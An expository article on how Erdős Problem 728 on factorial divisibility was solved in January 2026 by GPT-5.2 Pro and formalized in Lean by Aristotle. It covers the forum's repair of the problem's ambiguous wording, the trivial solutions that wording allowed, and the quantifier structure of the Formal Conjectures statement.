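# Formalizing the proof of Erdős Problem 728 in Lean with Aristotle

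## The problem, the tools and the events of January 2026

Erdős Problem 728 is a question in number theory about when one product of factorials divides another. Paul Erdős published it in 1975 with Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus, in a paper on the prime factors of binomial coefficients. In January 2026 two AI systems solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a proof in mathematical English, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, translated that proof into code that the proof checker Lean accepts. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI acting autonomously. Before the problem could be solved, people had to settle what it was, because its published wording was loose enough to allow trivial solutions.

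### The question

The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 5! = 1·2·3·4·5 = 120. One number divides another if it goes into it with no remainder, and the sign for "divides" is a vertical bar. Problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which

a!·b! ∣ n!·(a+b−n)!

and it asks how far a+b can exceed n. The excess, k = a+b−n, is the gap.

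When a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, the gap a + b − n is 2. The left side is 5!·3! = 120·6 = 720, and the right side is 6!·2! = 720·2 = 1440. Since 1440 is twice 720, the divisibility holds. If a and b are both 4 instead, the sum and the gap stay the same, but 4!·4! = 576 does not divide 1440, because 576 has six factors of 2 and 1440 has only five. So whether the divisibility holds depends on the particular a and b as well as the size of the gap.

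When the gap is zero, a!·b! always divides n!, because n!/(a!·b!) is the number of ways to choose a objects out of n. The problem becomes interesting when a+b exceeds n. The gap is then naturally compared with log n, the natural logarithm of n, which grows very slowly (the logarithm of a million is about 13.8). In 1968, Erdős proved that under the stricter condition that a!·b! divides n! alone, the gap cannot exceed a fixed multiple of log n.

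Counting factors of 2 shows why. The exponent of 2 in n! equals n minus the number of 1s in the binary expansion of n. If a!·b! divides n!, then a+b, minus the number of 1s in a and b, is at most n minus the number of 1s in n. The gap k = a+b−n is therefore no larger than the number of 1s in a and b together, and numbers up to n have only about log n/log 2 binary digits each. In Problem 728 the right-hand side also contains (a+b−n)!, which contributes nearly k more factors of 2. These roughly offset the gap, so the 1968 bound no longer applies.

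The January 2026 result is that, for any constants 0 < C < C′, there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) that satisfy the divisibility condition and have a gap strictly between C log n and C′ log n, with a and b both close to n/2. For example, the constants could be 100 and 101. In the small example, the gap is only about 1.1 times log n.

### The website and its forum

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started the Erdős Problems website in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he intended the list for his own use and launched it with a couple of hundred entries. Each problem has a page with its wording and status, and where Erdős was unclear, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version himself. In August 2025 he added comments,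 and the threads under the problems became the site's forum. By 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 576 of them as resolved and 318 as having a solution in Lean. "Open" on the site means little more than that somebody looked for a published solution and did not find one.

### Lean, Mathlib and Formal Conjectures

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or an AI system writes definitions, statements and proofs in it as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a finished proof. Users can split a long argument into many short lemmas, which different people or programs can prove separately. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, presents this as a main attraction for mathematicians, who can reassemble the pieces and be confident in each one.

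Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that already contains factorials, divisibility, logarithms and many theorems about them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes it as the largest formal mathematics library available. The proof of Problem 728 uses material from Mathlib, including Kummer's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about the prime factors of binomial coefficients.

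Lean code keeps what a theorem claims apart from the argument for it. The small case above could look like this:

```
theorem small_case :
    Nat.factorial 5 * Nat.factorial 3 ∣
      Nat.factorial 6 * Nat.factorial 2 := by
  decide
```

The formal statement is the part between the first colon and `:=`. The formal proof comes after `:=` and here is a single command, `decide`, which tells Lean to settle the claim by calculation. If the author writes `sorry` instead of `decide`, Lean still checks that the statement makes grammatical sense, but it warns that the proof is missing. For Problem 728, the statement takes a few lines and the proof takes a file of lemmas. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement expresses what Erdős and his co-authors wanted to know.

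Formal Conjectures is a public collection of such statements, which Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. The entry for an open problem has a formal statement, an English version and a `sorry` in place of the proof. The *Formal Conjectures* paper counts 7,559 statements: 1,642 open research problems, 2,923 solved ones, and 2,994 supporting statements such as textbook facts and sanity checks. Only 1,234 of the solved research problems have a formal proof on record, so a statement in Lean doesn't mean that a proof in Lean exists. The project also warns on its package page that a formal statement may miss nuances of the original conjecture, and it asks for careful human review.

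### The people

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, operated the two AI systems. He had been trying Erdős problems on language models since late 2025 with a friend, Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college before dropping out. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that they began by giving randomly chosen problems to a free version of ChatGPT, and that an AI researcher later gave each of them a Pro subscription. Quanta Magazine credits both friends with solving Problem 728, while Sothanaphan names only Barreto.

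On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had dealt with the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto conceded the point and asked the other members to search the literature more thoroughly on problems marked open.

Boris Alexeev, a mathematician, had earlier used Aristotle to prove Problem 124, starting from a statement in Formal Conjectures. He produced the version of the 728 proof that later readers have mostly worked from. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the forum's most prolific commenter, wrote that version up in English.

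Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, took part in the discussion and later gave the result much of its publicity. He also keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* relays some of the warnings he attaches to it, including that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that one open for fifty years may never have had a serious attempt. The second warning fits 728 fairly well, since the problem's defective wording gave people little reason to work on it.

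The website's page for the problem also includes thanks to Mathlib contributor Yaël Dillies and to Moritz Firsching of Google, the contact author of the Formal Conjectures paper.

### From 4 to 12 January 2026

On 4 January Barreto announced in the forum that he had a Lean proof from Aristotle, based on an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof resolved one version of the problem, but the wording on the website was vague, and nobody could be sure that Erdős had meant this version. The participants discussed it and reached a consensus that Barreto had a partial result.

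On 5 January he went back to GPT-5.2 Pro and asked whether its argument could be strengthened to cover the version that forum users had by then identified as the real problem. The model responded with a new argument for that version. Aristotle used that response to produce a formal proof on 6 January.

Some participants then thought that the second argument rested on a human's mathematical observation, which would have weakened the claim that AI had done the work alone. Barreto explained that he had only asked whether the constant multiplying log n could be made arbitrarily large, and that the model had found and fixed without help the step in its first proof that discarded the factor k!. Tao accepted this account, and his support helped to settle the matter. He wrote, a little more cautiously, that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after feedback on an initial attempt,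 and in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. On this evidence, the machines produced the proof after people on the forum had chosen what the second attempt should prove.

Press accounts tend to treat the two attempts as one. The Decoder dates a proof of "a tightened version of the problem", which Aristotle then translated, to 4 January, and Quanta Magazine also reports a solution by that day. Sothanaphan, who took part in the thread, separates the attempts, and his dates are more reliable. The 4 January proof is the one the forum judged partial, and the proof that counts as the solution is from 6 January.

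Also on 6 January, Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own proof to get a simpler one. The result is the Lean file `Erdos728b.lean`. The *Erdős Problem 728* entry in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures credits Barreto and ChatGPT-5.2 with the proof and Alexeev, using Aristotle, with the formalization.

After the Christmas episode, there was an obvious worry that somebody had solved 728 long ago. A forum participant who goes by KoishiChan, and who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature. The search found no earlier solution, though there were older results of a similar kind. On 11 January Carl Pomerance, the author of some of those results, replied to a question from the forum that he could probably get something similar by modifying his own earlier argument. He then did so in a short note. In the meantime, AI had solved Problems 729 and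 401, on 10 and 11 January, and modified versions of the 728 argument turned out to solve them too.

By then the proof had been translated from English into Lean, and Alexeev's rerun had produced a shorter Lean version. Few mathematicians can comfortably read a proof in that form. Sothanaphan posted an English write-up to the preprint server arXiv on 12 January and revised it several times that month. He worked backwards from Alexeev's file with the help of ChatGPT, which wrote a large fraction of the text, and he checked everything by hand to the standard he would want for a journal submission. His write-up therefore describes the simplified Lean proof rather than reproducing the argument GPT-5.2 Pro first gave Barreto.

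## Which question to prove: the readings of Problem 728

Lean had accepted Barreto's proof of 4 January, but forum members still had to decide whether the theorem it proved was Problem 728. This was hard because neither the 1975 paper nor the website had stated the problem precisely.

### The original wording

The question takes up two sentences near the end of the paper. Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975), in *On the Prime Factors of (2n)*, were mainly interested in the central binomial coefficient, which is the number of ways to choose n objects out of 2n. They closed with "a few random remarks" about divisibility. In one of these they suppose that a > εn, b > εn and a+b > n + c log n, and they ask whether it can happen that

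n!·(a+b−n)! / (a!·b!)

is an integer. They don't specify ε or c. Presumably ε is a small fixed number, so that the first two conditions stop a and b from being a negligible fraction of n.

Bloom's website stated the question in a more standard form: for "sufficiently small" C > 0 and ε > 0, are there infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n with a ≥ εn, b ≥ εn and a+b > n + C log n that satisfy the divisibility condition? The website added the phrases "sufficiently small" and "infinitely many" to the question.

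A Lean statement has to introduce each variable with "for every" or "there exists", in a definite order, and neither wording gives enough information to do this. In the 1975 version, c could be one particular constant or any constant, and a single example would be enough to satisfy "can happen". In the website's version, "sufficiently small" could apply to ε alone or to C as well. All of these options lead to a theorem of no interest, because neither wording limits how large a and b can be.

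### The trivial solutions

The simplest trivial solution is a = b = n. The gap is then n+n−n = n, so both sides of the divisibility condition are n!·n!. For any constant C, this gap is bigger than C log n once n is large enough, so there are infinitely many such solutions, but we learn nothing about factorials from them.

Setting a = n works with any b, because the gap is then equal to b and both sides are n!·b!. The lower bounds on a and b seem meant to rule this out. They would if the gap had to be about log n, since b would then also be about log n, which is less than εn for large n. But the wording only requires the gap to be *more* than C log n, so b can be as large as n, and the lower bounds don't exclude these solutions.

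AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, found a less obvious family. Choose any n and any w ≥ 0, and set

a = n+w+1 and b = (n+w+1)!/n! − 1.

Write P for (n+w+1)!/n!, which is the product of the whole numbers from n+1 to n+w+1. Then a! = n!·P and b! = (P−1)!. Multiplying these gives a!·b! = n!·P·(P−1)! = n!·P!. The gap is a+b−n = P+w, so the right-hand side of the divisibility condition is n!·(P+w)!. Cancelling n!·P! leaves (P+1)(P+2)…(P+w), which is a whole number. (If w = 0 there is nothing left to multiply, and the quotient is 1.)

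For n = 4 and w = 1, P is 5·6 = 30, so a = 6 and b = 29. The left side is 6!·29! = 4!·30·29! = 4!·30!. The gap a + b − n is 31, so the right side is 4!·31! and the quotient is 31. The trick is to choose b so that the product of the extra factors in a! is b + 1, which turns b! into (b + 1)!.

Both of these families have a or b at least as large as n, so it is natural to ask for a and b to be smaller than n. This isn't enough either. Let b = n−1 and let a be a divisor of n. The gap is a−1, and

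n!·(a−1)! / (a!·(n−1)!) = n/a,

which is a whole number because a divides n. For n = 10 and a = 5, we get b = 9, a gap of 4 and a quotient of 2. To meet the condition a ≥ εn, a has to be a large divisor, such as n/2. Every even n therefore gives a solution with a gap of n/2 − 1, which is again far more than any fixed multiple of log n when n is large.

The same cancellation shows what makes this family easy. Suppose b is less than n, and write b = n−j. The gap is then a−j, and if a is at least j the quotient becomes

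n(n−1)…(n−j+1) / a(a−1)…(a−j+1),

with j factors on the top and j on the bottom. When j = 1, only one number has to divide another. The problem gets hard when j grows with n, because then a long product has to divide another long product.

### Three ways to repair the wording

One could repair the wording by requiring a, b ≤ n, by requiring a, b ≤ (1−ε)n, or by restricting the gap so that C log n < a+b−n < C′ log n. Each repair keeps the original lower bounds on a and b. The table shows how each one affects the trivial families when n is large.

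| Trivial family | a, b ≤ n | a, b ≤ (1−ε)n | Two-sided window |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = n+w+1, b = (n+w+1)!/n! − 1 | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| a = b = n | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| b = n−1, a a large divisor of n | allowed | excluded | excluded |

The bound a, b ≤ n removes AlphaProof's family, where a is always greater than n, but not the other two. Making the inequality strict would also remove a = b = n, but not the divisor family.

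The bound a, b ≤ (1−ε)n removes all three. It forces j to be at least εn, so the number of factors that have to divide one another grows in proportion to n. Sothanaphan presents this bound as one way to exclude the easy examples and includes it in the main theorem of the write-up.

The two-sided window instead excludes the trivial families by bounding the gap from above. In all three families the gap is at least roughly εn, which exceeds C′ log n once n is large. Google DeepMind's entry in Formal Conjectures uses this repair, and it attributes the triviality of the website's version to a missing assumption that a+b exceeds n by at most a fixed multiple of log n.

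The last two repairs are more closely related than they look. If b ≥ εn and the gap is less than C′ log n, then a is less than (1−ε)n + C′ log n. So the window and the original lower bounds together almost imply the upper bounds. The upper bounds don't imply the window, because they allow the gap to be a fixed fraction of n.

This makes the window the stricter of the two repairs. A solution with a gap of (log n)² would answer the original question but fall outside the window for large n. Excluding it is slightly odd, since a larger gap seems more impressive. But the window forces a proof to deal with gaps of the size that the 1975 paper was discussing, and proving that the gap can lie between C log n and C′ log n also proves that it can exceed C log n.

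In the end, the mathematics did not require a choice between these readings. The solutions found in January have b = n/2 and a only slightly larger, so they easily meet the upper bounds, and their gaps can be made to fit any chosen window. Sothanaphan credits Tao with observing that the method also works for much larger gaps, up to about exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log n.

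### Small C or every C

The other ambiguity did affect the outcome. Under the weaker reading of the website's wording, both ε and C are "sufficiently small", so solutions whose gap exceeds, say, 0.01 log n are enough. Under the stronger reading, only ε is small, and solutions must exist for every C, however large.

ε needs to be small. If ε were greater than 1/2, then a+b would be at least 2εn, and the gap would be at least a fixed fraction of n, so no solution could stay in the two-sided window as n grew. C needs no such restriction, because making it smaller makes the problem easier.

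The 1975 paper doesn't settle the matter explicitly, but the passage around the question favours the stronger reading. Just before it, Erdős and his co-authors recall the 1968 result that a!·b! cannot divide n! if a+b is more than n + c log n, for a certain absolute constant c. They add that a gap of c log n does occur for some positive c. In fact, Erdős and colleagues state that

(2n)! / (n!·[n + c log n]!)

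is an integer for all n outside a set of density zero, where the square brackets mean rounding down. (A set has density zero if the proportion of whole numbers up to x that belong to it tends to zero as x grows.) They leave out the proof, calling the proofs of these results "fairly simple".

This remark already answers the small-C version of Problem 728. Let m be the remark's n, and let the problem's n be 2m. Let b = m and a = m + [c log m]. Then a!·b! divides n!, so it also divides n!·(a+b−n)!. Both a and b are about n/2, and a+b−n is about c log n. If the authors had meant the small-C version, they would have been asking a question they had answered a few lines earlier.

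The result was already known before 1975. Erdős had set the 1968 theorem as a problem in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*, and according to Sothanaphan, the published solutions include the same statement about almost all n, for a sufficiently small constant. So if the forum had accepted the small-C reading, it would have had to accept that people had solved the problem long before GPT-5.2 Pro.

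The sentence just before the question is further evidence that c can be any constant. In it, the authors ask whether "to every c" there is a k such that, for infinitely many n, suitable a and b exist with a+b > n + c log n and no prime above k in the denominator of n!/(a!·b!). (This k is a bound on primes and is unrelated to the gap.) This became Problem 729 on the website. The next sentence, which poses Problem 728, starts with "Also" and uses the same inequality with the same letter c, so it would be strange if c had changed from any constant to a very small one.

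### Why the first proof could not be extended

Barreto's first proof covered only small C. It showed that a!·b! divides n!, which is a stricter condition than the problem's requirement that a!·b! divides n!·k!, where k is the gap. Any solution of the stricter condition also solves the original one, so the proof was valid. But the 1968 theorem limits the gap under the stricter condition, so the same argument could not have been extended beyond that limit.

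The limit comes from Legendre's formula, which gives the exponent of a prime p in n! as

⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ + …

Here ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The first term counts the multiples of p up to n, the next adds one more for each multiple of p², and so on.

When p = 2, we can write n in binary. A 1 in the position worth 2ⁱ contributes 2ⁱ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1 = 2ⁱ − 1 to the sum, which is one less than its value. Adding these contributions gives n − s(n), where s(n) is the number of 1s in the binary expansion of n. For n = 6, which is 110 in binary, the formula gives 3 + 1 = 4, which equals 6 − 2.

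When a!·b! divides n!, comparing the factors of 2 on each side gives

k ≤ s(a) + s(b) − s(n).

Neither a nor b can exceed n here, so each has at most log n/log 2 + 1 binary digits, and no more 1s than that. Since s(n) is at least 1,

k ≤ 2 log n/log 2 + 1 ≈ 2.89 log n + 1.

A gap of 3 log n is therefore impossible once n is above roughly 6,200, and so is a gap of 100 log n. This bound holds for every choice of a and b. For typical numbers in the symmetric family, where n = 2m, b = m and a = m+k, the limit is lower. Sothanaphan shows that for almost all m the stricter condition holds for gaps up to c log m if c is below 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.72, and fails for a gap of c log m if c is larger.

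The number 0.72 also comes from binary digits. In the symmetric family, the stricter condition requires the product (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) to divide the central binomial coefficient (2m)!/(m!·m!). By Legendre's formula, the exponent of 2 in that coefficient is s(m), the number of 1s in the binary expansion of m. For a typical m, about half of the binary digits are 1s, so s(m) is about 0.72 log m. A product of k consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by k!, so it contains at least k − s(k) factors of 2, which is nearly k when k is large. For a typical m, the product therefore has too many factors of 2 to divide the coefficient once k is noticeably larger than 0.72 log m.

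Restoring k! changes the inequality completely. The right-hand side gains k − s(k) factors of 2, so the condition becomes

(a − s(a)) + (b − s(b)) ≤ (n − s(n)) + (k − s(k)).

Since a+b = n+k, the numbers themselves cancel, leaving

s(n) + s(k) ≤ s(a) + s(b).

The inequality no longer depends on the size of the gap, only on the digits. In the small example with a = 5, b = 3, n = 6 and k = 2, it is 2+1 ≤ 2+2, which is true. With a = b = 4 it becomes 2+1 ≤ 1+1, which is false, and the divisibility fails as well. A solution must also pass the corresponding test for every other prime. But the powers of 2 no longer limit the gap to a constant times log n, so there was some hope of finding solutions for every C.

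### The forum's verdict

The participants discussed in the thread what Problem 728 meant and settled on the version with arbitrarily large C. They had no formal procedure for deciding this.

The website now says that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended", and Google DeepMind's entry repeats the sentence. "Appears" seems like the right word, because people on the forum made a good argument about what the authors meant but had no statement from the authors that settled it.

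Tao was blunter, calling Erdős's original statement "misformulated". He added that a reconstruction in the intended spirit was "only obtained in the last few months", which helps explain why nobody had published on the problem. The question that the AI systems answered was therefore much newer than the paper that posed the original problem. Tao's "last few months" probably refers to the work on the trivial solutions, since Sothanaphan dates the decision about C to after 4 January.

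Tao's criticism applies more to some of the defects than to others. The trivial solutions exist because the 1975 question itself puts no upper limit on a, b or the gap, but the confusion over "sufficiently small" arose on the website.

### Whether it is still Erdős's question

The main argument for treating the reconstructed question as Erdős's own is that he cannot have meant the literal one. Four experienced number theorists would not have published a question that a = b = n answers. Their lower bounds on a and b show that they were trying to exclude degenerate cases and missed some.

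The January change also made the task harder, which makes it less suspicious than weakening the question to fit an existing proof would have been. Lean had already accepted a proof, but people rejected it as a full solution because the question it answered was too easy.

The argument against choosing a reading by guessing what was intended is that nobody can check the guess. The 1975 paper contains neither the two-sided window nor the bound (1−ε)n. People added both about fifty years later.

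It is also unclear how many solutions the authors wanted. In the neighbouring question they ask for infinitely many n and then wonder in brackets whether all large n would work, so they could make this distinction when they cared about it. "Can it happen" might be a request for one example, infinitely many, or a general rule. The January theorem gives infinitely many. Sothanaphan's later extension covers almost all m in the symmetric family, and so almost all even n, but not every large n.

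The evidence for the reconstruction's reading of C seems fairly strong, because the small-C version was already solved and the authors knew it. The exact form of the upper limit is more arbitrary, but the January solutions satisfy both of the repairs that work, so the choice between them matters little. It would be a more serious mistake to describe the result as solving a question that had resisted mathematicians since 1975, because as far as anyone knows, no mathematician had seriously tried to solve the version that the forum settled on.

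## Writing the chosen reading as a Lean statement

The forum settled its reading of Problem 728 in English, and somebody then had to write it in Lean. The project description of *Formal Conjectures* says that formalizing a conjecture is useful in itself because it can help clarify the conjecture's meaning. It also warns that stating a problem accurately is hard without an accompanying proof. Mathematicians often notice that a statement is faulty when they try to prove it and find the proof suspiciously easy or impossible, but a statement that nobody has tried to prove hasn't had this check.

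### The statement and its parts

Google DeepMind's entry for Problem 728 contains a theorem called `erdos_728`. The table below goes through its statement in order, with explicit types for readability. In the table, ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", ℝ is the set of real numbers, and ℕ is the set of natural numbers, including 0. In the Lean file, ∧ also joins the conditions in the last five rows.

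| Lean | English |
|---|---|
| `True ↔` | The answer is yes: |
| `∀ᶠ ε : ℝ in nhdsWithin 0 (Set.Ioi 0)` | for every sufficiently small real ε > 0, |
| `∀ C > (0 : ℝ), ∀ C' > C` | for every real C > 0 and every larger C′, |
| `∃ a b n : ℕ` | there are natural numbers a, b and n such that |
| `0 < n` | n is at least 1, |
| `ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b` | a and b are both greater than εn, |
| `a.factorial * b.factorial ∣ n.factorial * (a + b - n).factorial` | a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, |
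| `a + b > n + C * Real.log n` | the gap is more than C log n |
| `a + b < n + C' * Real.log n` | and less than C′ log n. |

The opening `True ↔` follows the collection's convention for yes-or-no questions. A copy of the collection on the website Hugging Face contains many examples. Problem 10 is the question of whether there is a fixed k such that one can reach any integer by starting from a prime and adding no more than k powers of 2. Its statement begins with `answer(sorry) ↔`, where `sorry` stands for an unknown answer. A theorem of Erdős, Pomerance and Sárközy, in the file for Problem 1004, begins with `answer(True) ↔` instead. "True if and only if P" is logically equivalent to P. The first word is still worth checking, because a proof of "False if and only if P" would show that P is false.

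In the next line, `Set.Ioi 0` is the set of real numbers greater than 0, and `nhdsWithin 0` restricts attention to members of that set near 0. With the quantifier `∀ᶠ` ("eventually for all") in front, the line means that there is some δ > 0 such that the rest of the statement holds for every ε strictly between 0 and δ. The statement can leave δ unspecified because numbers a and b that are greater than εn are also greater than any smaller multiple of n, so a proof for one value of ε covers all smaller values. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that the Lean version has a > εn where the website has a ≥ εn.

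For example, when ε = 0.1, C = 1 and C′ = 2, the values a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 meet every condition. Both a and b are greater than 0.6, 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1440, and a+b = 8 lies in the window between 6 + log 6 ≈ 7.79 and 6 + 2 log 6 ≈ 9.58. This calculation is enough for one window, but the theorem is difficult because it must cover every window.

### Why ε comes before C

The variables appear in the order ε, C, C′, and then a, b and n. Each may depend on those before it but not on those after it. In particular, a single threshold δ has to work for all windows.

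If ε were quantified after C and C′, its threshold could depend on the window, and the statement would become trivial. For example, if the window runs from 100 log n to 101 log n and n is a million, the gap has to lie between about 1,381.6 and 1,395.4. Choosing a = n and b = 1,390 gives a gap of 1,390, and both sides of the divisibility condition equal n!·1,390!. Since b is 0.00139n, this triple works for every ε below 0.00139. The same construction works for every other window, with a threshold that depends on the window.

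The actual statement fixes ε before it introduces the window. If ε is 0.1 and n is a million, b must be greater than 100,000, so the triple fails.

Other entries in the collection use the opposite order where the mathematics requires it. The statement of Problem 1004, which concerns Euler's totient function, begins with "for every c > 0, for all sufficiently large x", so how large x has to be may depend on c. Lean accepts both orders, and a reader who skims the quantifiers could easily confuse them.

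### Who wrote it, and when

The published accounts don't make clear who wrote this statement. Google DeepMind's entry credits Alexeev with using Aristotle to formalize the result in Lean. That sentence follows a description of what Barreto and GPT-5.2 Pro proved, so it most naturally refers to the proof, and Alexeev may not have chosen the wording of the theorem.

Sothanaphan identifies the final theorem in Alexeev's file as `erdos_728_fc`. The suffix probably stands for Formal Conjectures, which would mean that the file and the collection share a statement, but the name doesn't show which had it first. The website thanks Dillies and Firsching, which suggests that people from the Lean community helped with the wording, though it is unclear what either of them did.

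The date when the upper bound C′ entered Formal Conjectures is also uncertain. On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the constant could be arbitrarily large, a question that needs only a lower bound on the gap. The write-up submitted on 12 January states the result with two constants, so the two-sided window was in use within about a week of the first announcement.

There may well have been an earlier Lean version without the upper bound, because AlphaProof, which found one of the trivial families, searches for Lean proofs and would have needed a Lean statement. Whoever wrote the comment in the entry that the website "currently displays a simpler (trivial) version" knew that the one-sided question was trivial. Neither Sothanaphan nor the entry names the person who fixed it.

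Someone who writes a theorem after seeing its proof can unintentionally choose a version that suits the proof. The order of events matters less here because the statement is only a few lines long and anyone can compare it with the question.

Unlike the website's wording, the formal version puts an upper limit on the gap and requires solutions for every C, not only for small C. Both changes make the theorem harder to prove, so they are safe when the outcome is a proof. A disproof would have been harder to interpret, because it might have shown only that some very narrow window has no solutions. The formal version also drops "infinitely many" and requires only one triple, which seems to make the theorem easier to prove.

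### From one triple to infinitely many

The collection's standard way to write "infinitely many" is `Set.Infinite`. Problem 1003, on whether φ(n) = φ(n+1) has infinitely many solutions, applies it to the set of solutions. The statement for Problem 728 only has `∃ a b n`, so for any given ε, C and C′, a single triple is enough.

It still implies that there are infinitely many, because it applies to every window. Take ε below the threshold and any window, say with C = 1 and C′ = 2. Split the interval from 1 to 2 into infinitely many pieces that do not overlap:

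(1, 1.5), (1.5, 1.75), (1.75, 1.875), …

Each piece is half as long as the one before it. The ends of each piece are a permitted choice of C and C′, so the statement gives a triple for each piece. The ratio of the gap to log n is between 1 and 1.5 for the first triple, between 1.5 and 1.75 for the second, and so on. Triples from different pieces are different because each triple has only one ratio. They all lie in the original window, so it contains infinitely many solutions.

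For a general window, the dividing points are C′ − (C′−C)/2ⁱ for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same ε must work for every piece, which is another reason to put ε first. The ratio also makes sense only if log n is positive, which the window guarantees. If log n were zero, the gap would have to be both more and less than zero.

The shorter form is a reasonable choice for a program searching for a proof, since it has only one triple to construct. But a version with `Set.Infinite` would have been easier for people to check. Its exact quantifier order would also have mattered less, because infinitely many solutions for one fixed ε cannot all come from the trick with a = n and a small b.

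### The missing upper bounds on a and b

The formal statement does not require a and b to be at most (1−ε)n, as Sothanaphan's main theorem does. The window and the lower bounds together nearly imply this condition, since they keep both a and b below (1−ε)n + C′ log n. But when n is small, C′ log n can be large compared with n, so a solution may violate the upper bound. For example, a = b = n = 10 violates it because neither a nor b is below n.

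This can happen only finitely often in a given window. For each n, the condition a+b < n + C′ log n leaves only finitely many choices of a and b. An infinite family of different triples must therefore involve infinitely many values of n, and these values must grow without limit. Once n is large enough, C′ log n is less than (ε/2)n, and the bound becomes

a < (1−ε/2)n.

For instance, with ε = 0.1 and C′ = 2, this happens for all n ≥ 215, and every solution then has both a and b below 0.95n.

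So the Lean theorem also implies an alternative repair of the original wording, one with explicit upper bounds, if we replace ε by ε/2. The lower bounds still hold because a number greater than εn is also greater than (ε/2)n. Then, for every sufficiently small ε and every window, infinitely many solutions have both a and b strictly between εn and (1−ε)n.

### Trivial solutions inside a window

The two-sided window excludes the trivial families when n is large, but the statement doesn't require n to be large. With a = b = n = 10, the gap is 10 and log 10 is about 2.30, so the gap is about 4.34 log n. This is inside the window for C = 3 and C′ = 5, so a trivial solution satisfies the formal statement with those constants.

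Higher windows do not prevent this either. Let a = n = 3 and b = 110. The gap is 110, which is about 100.1 times log 3, so the triple fits the window from 100 log n to 101 log n. The divisibility condition is only that 3!·110! divides 3!·110!. In fact, n = 3 takes care of every window with C′ at least C + 1. The interval from C log 3 to C′ log 3 is then more than 1.09 long, so there is a whole number strictly inside it, and one can use that number as b. (The lower bounds hold for every ε below 1/3.)

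The theorem is nontrivial because C′ can be as close to C as one likes. Fix ε and an upper constant C′, and consider the trivial solutions with a = n. Their gap is b, so they must satisfy

εn < b < C′ log n.

Since n grows faster than log n, only finitely many values of n allow any value of b, and each of these allows only finitely many. With ε = 0.1 and C′ = 101, there are many trivial solutions, all with n ≤ 9,220.

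The other known families also have only finitely many members that satisfy the upper limit, since their gaps are also at least roughly εn. AlphaProof's family has infinitely many members for each n, one for every w, but each member's gap is larger than both n and w, so only finitely many satisfy the limit.

So for any fixed ε and C′, the trivial solutions produce only finitely many values of the gap divided by log n. Any interval from C to C′ therefore contains a shorter interval that misses all of them, and the formal statement requires a solution there too. For example, when a = b = n, the ratio is about 4.10 at n = 9 and about 4.34 at n = 10, so no solution of this form has a ratio between 4.1 and 4.3. Other solutions with a = n, such as a = 11, b = 10, n = 11, still fall in that interval, so excluding every solution with a = n requires a narrower one.

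This also follows from the previous results. Every window contains infinitely many solutions, and only finitely many are trivial, so infinitely many are nontrivial. The argument covers any family, known or not, whose gap grows faster than log n. It would not exclude an easy family with a and b above εn and a gap of about C log n for every C, but such a family would answer the question the forum chose and show that the question was easy.

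### Subtraction, logarithms and types

Lean's conventions can change what a formula means even when the mathematics is right. The expression most likely to cause trouble here is `a + b - n`. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtraction stops at zero, and 8 − 10 is 0. If a = b = 4 and n = 10, `(a + b - n).factorial` is 0!, which equals 1, and the divisibility condition becomes 4!·4! ∣ 10!. This condition is true, but a + b is less than n, and the problem is about sums that exceed n.

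The lower end of the window excludes such cases. C is positive, and log n is at least zero when n is at least 1, so `a + b > n + C * Real.log n` forces a+b to be larger than n, and the subtraction gives its ordinary value. The two window inequalities themselves have sums on both sides, so they involve no subtraction.

The upper limit in the last line of the statement rules out n = 1, because log 1 = 0 and the gap would have to lie strictly between 0 and 0. Without that limit, the triple a = b = n = 1 would prove the whole theorem: 1 divides 1, both lower bounds hold for ε below 1, and 2 is greater than 1 + C·0 for every C. A one-sided statement that requires only one triple is therefore even weaker than the website's one-sided question, which requires infinitely many.

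The case n = 0 is similar, because Lean's library defines the logarithm of 0 as 0 so that the function has a value everywhere. If n didn't have to be positive, a = b = 1 and n = 0 would be a solution to a one-sided statement. The upper limit excludes this solution too, so the condition `0 < n` is redundant. It may be left over from an earlier version, or the author may have added it as a precaution.

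Factorial notation is another possible source of errors. According to Mathlib's documentation, names in Lean can end with an exclamation mark, so the factorial of n must be written `(n)!` or `n !` instead of `n!`. The documentation recommends the parentheses because Lean can parse the exclamation mark in `n !` as the sign for "not". This problem also needs parentheses because the statement uses the factorial of the whole difference a+b−n, and without them the factorial would apply to n alone. The entry's documentation page shows the unambiguous form `(a + b - n).factorial`.

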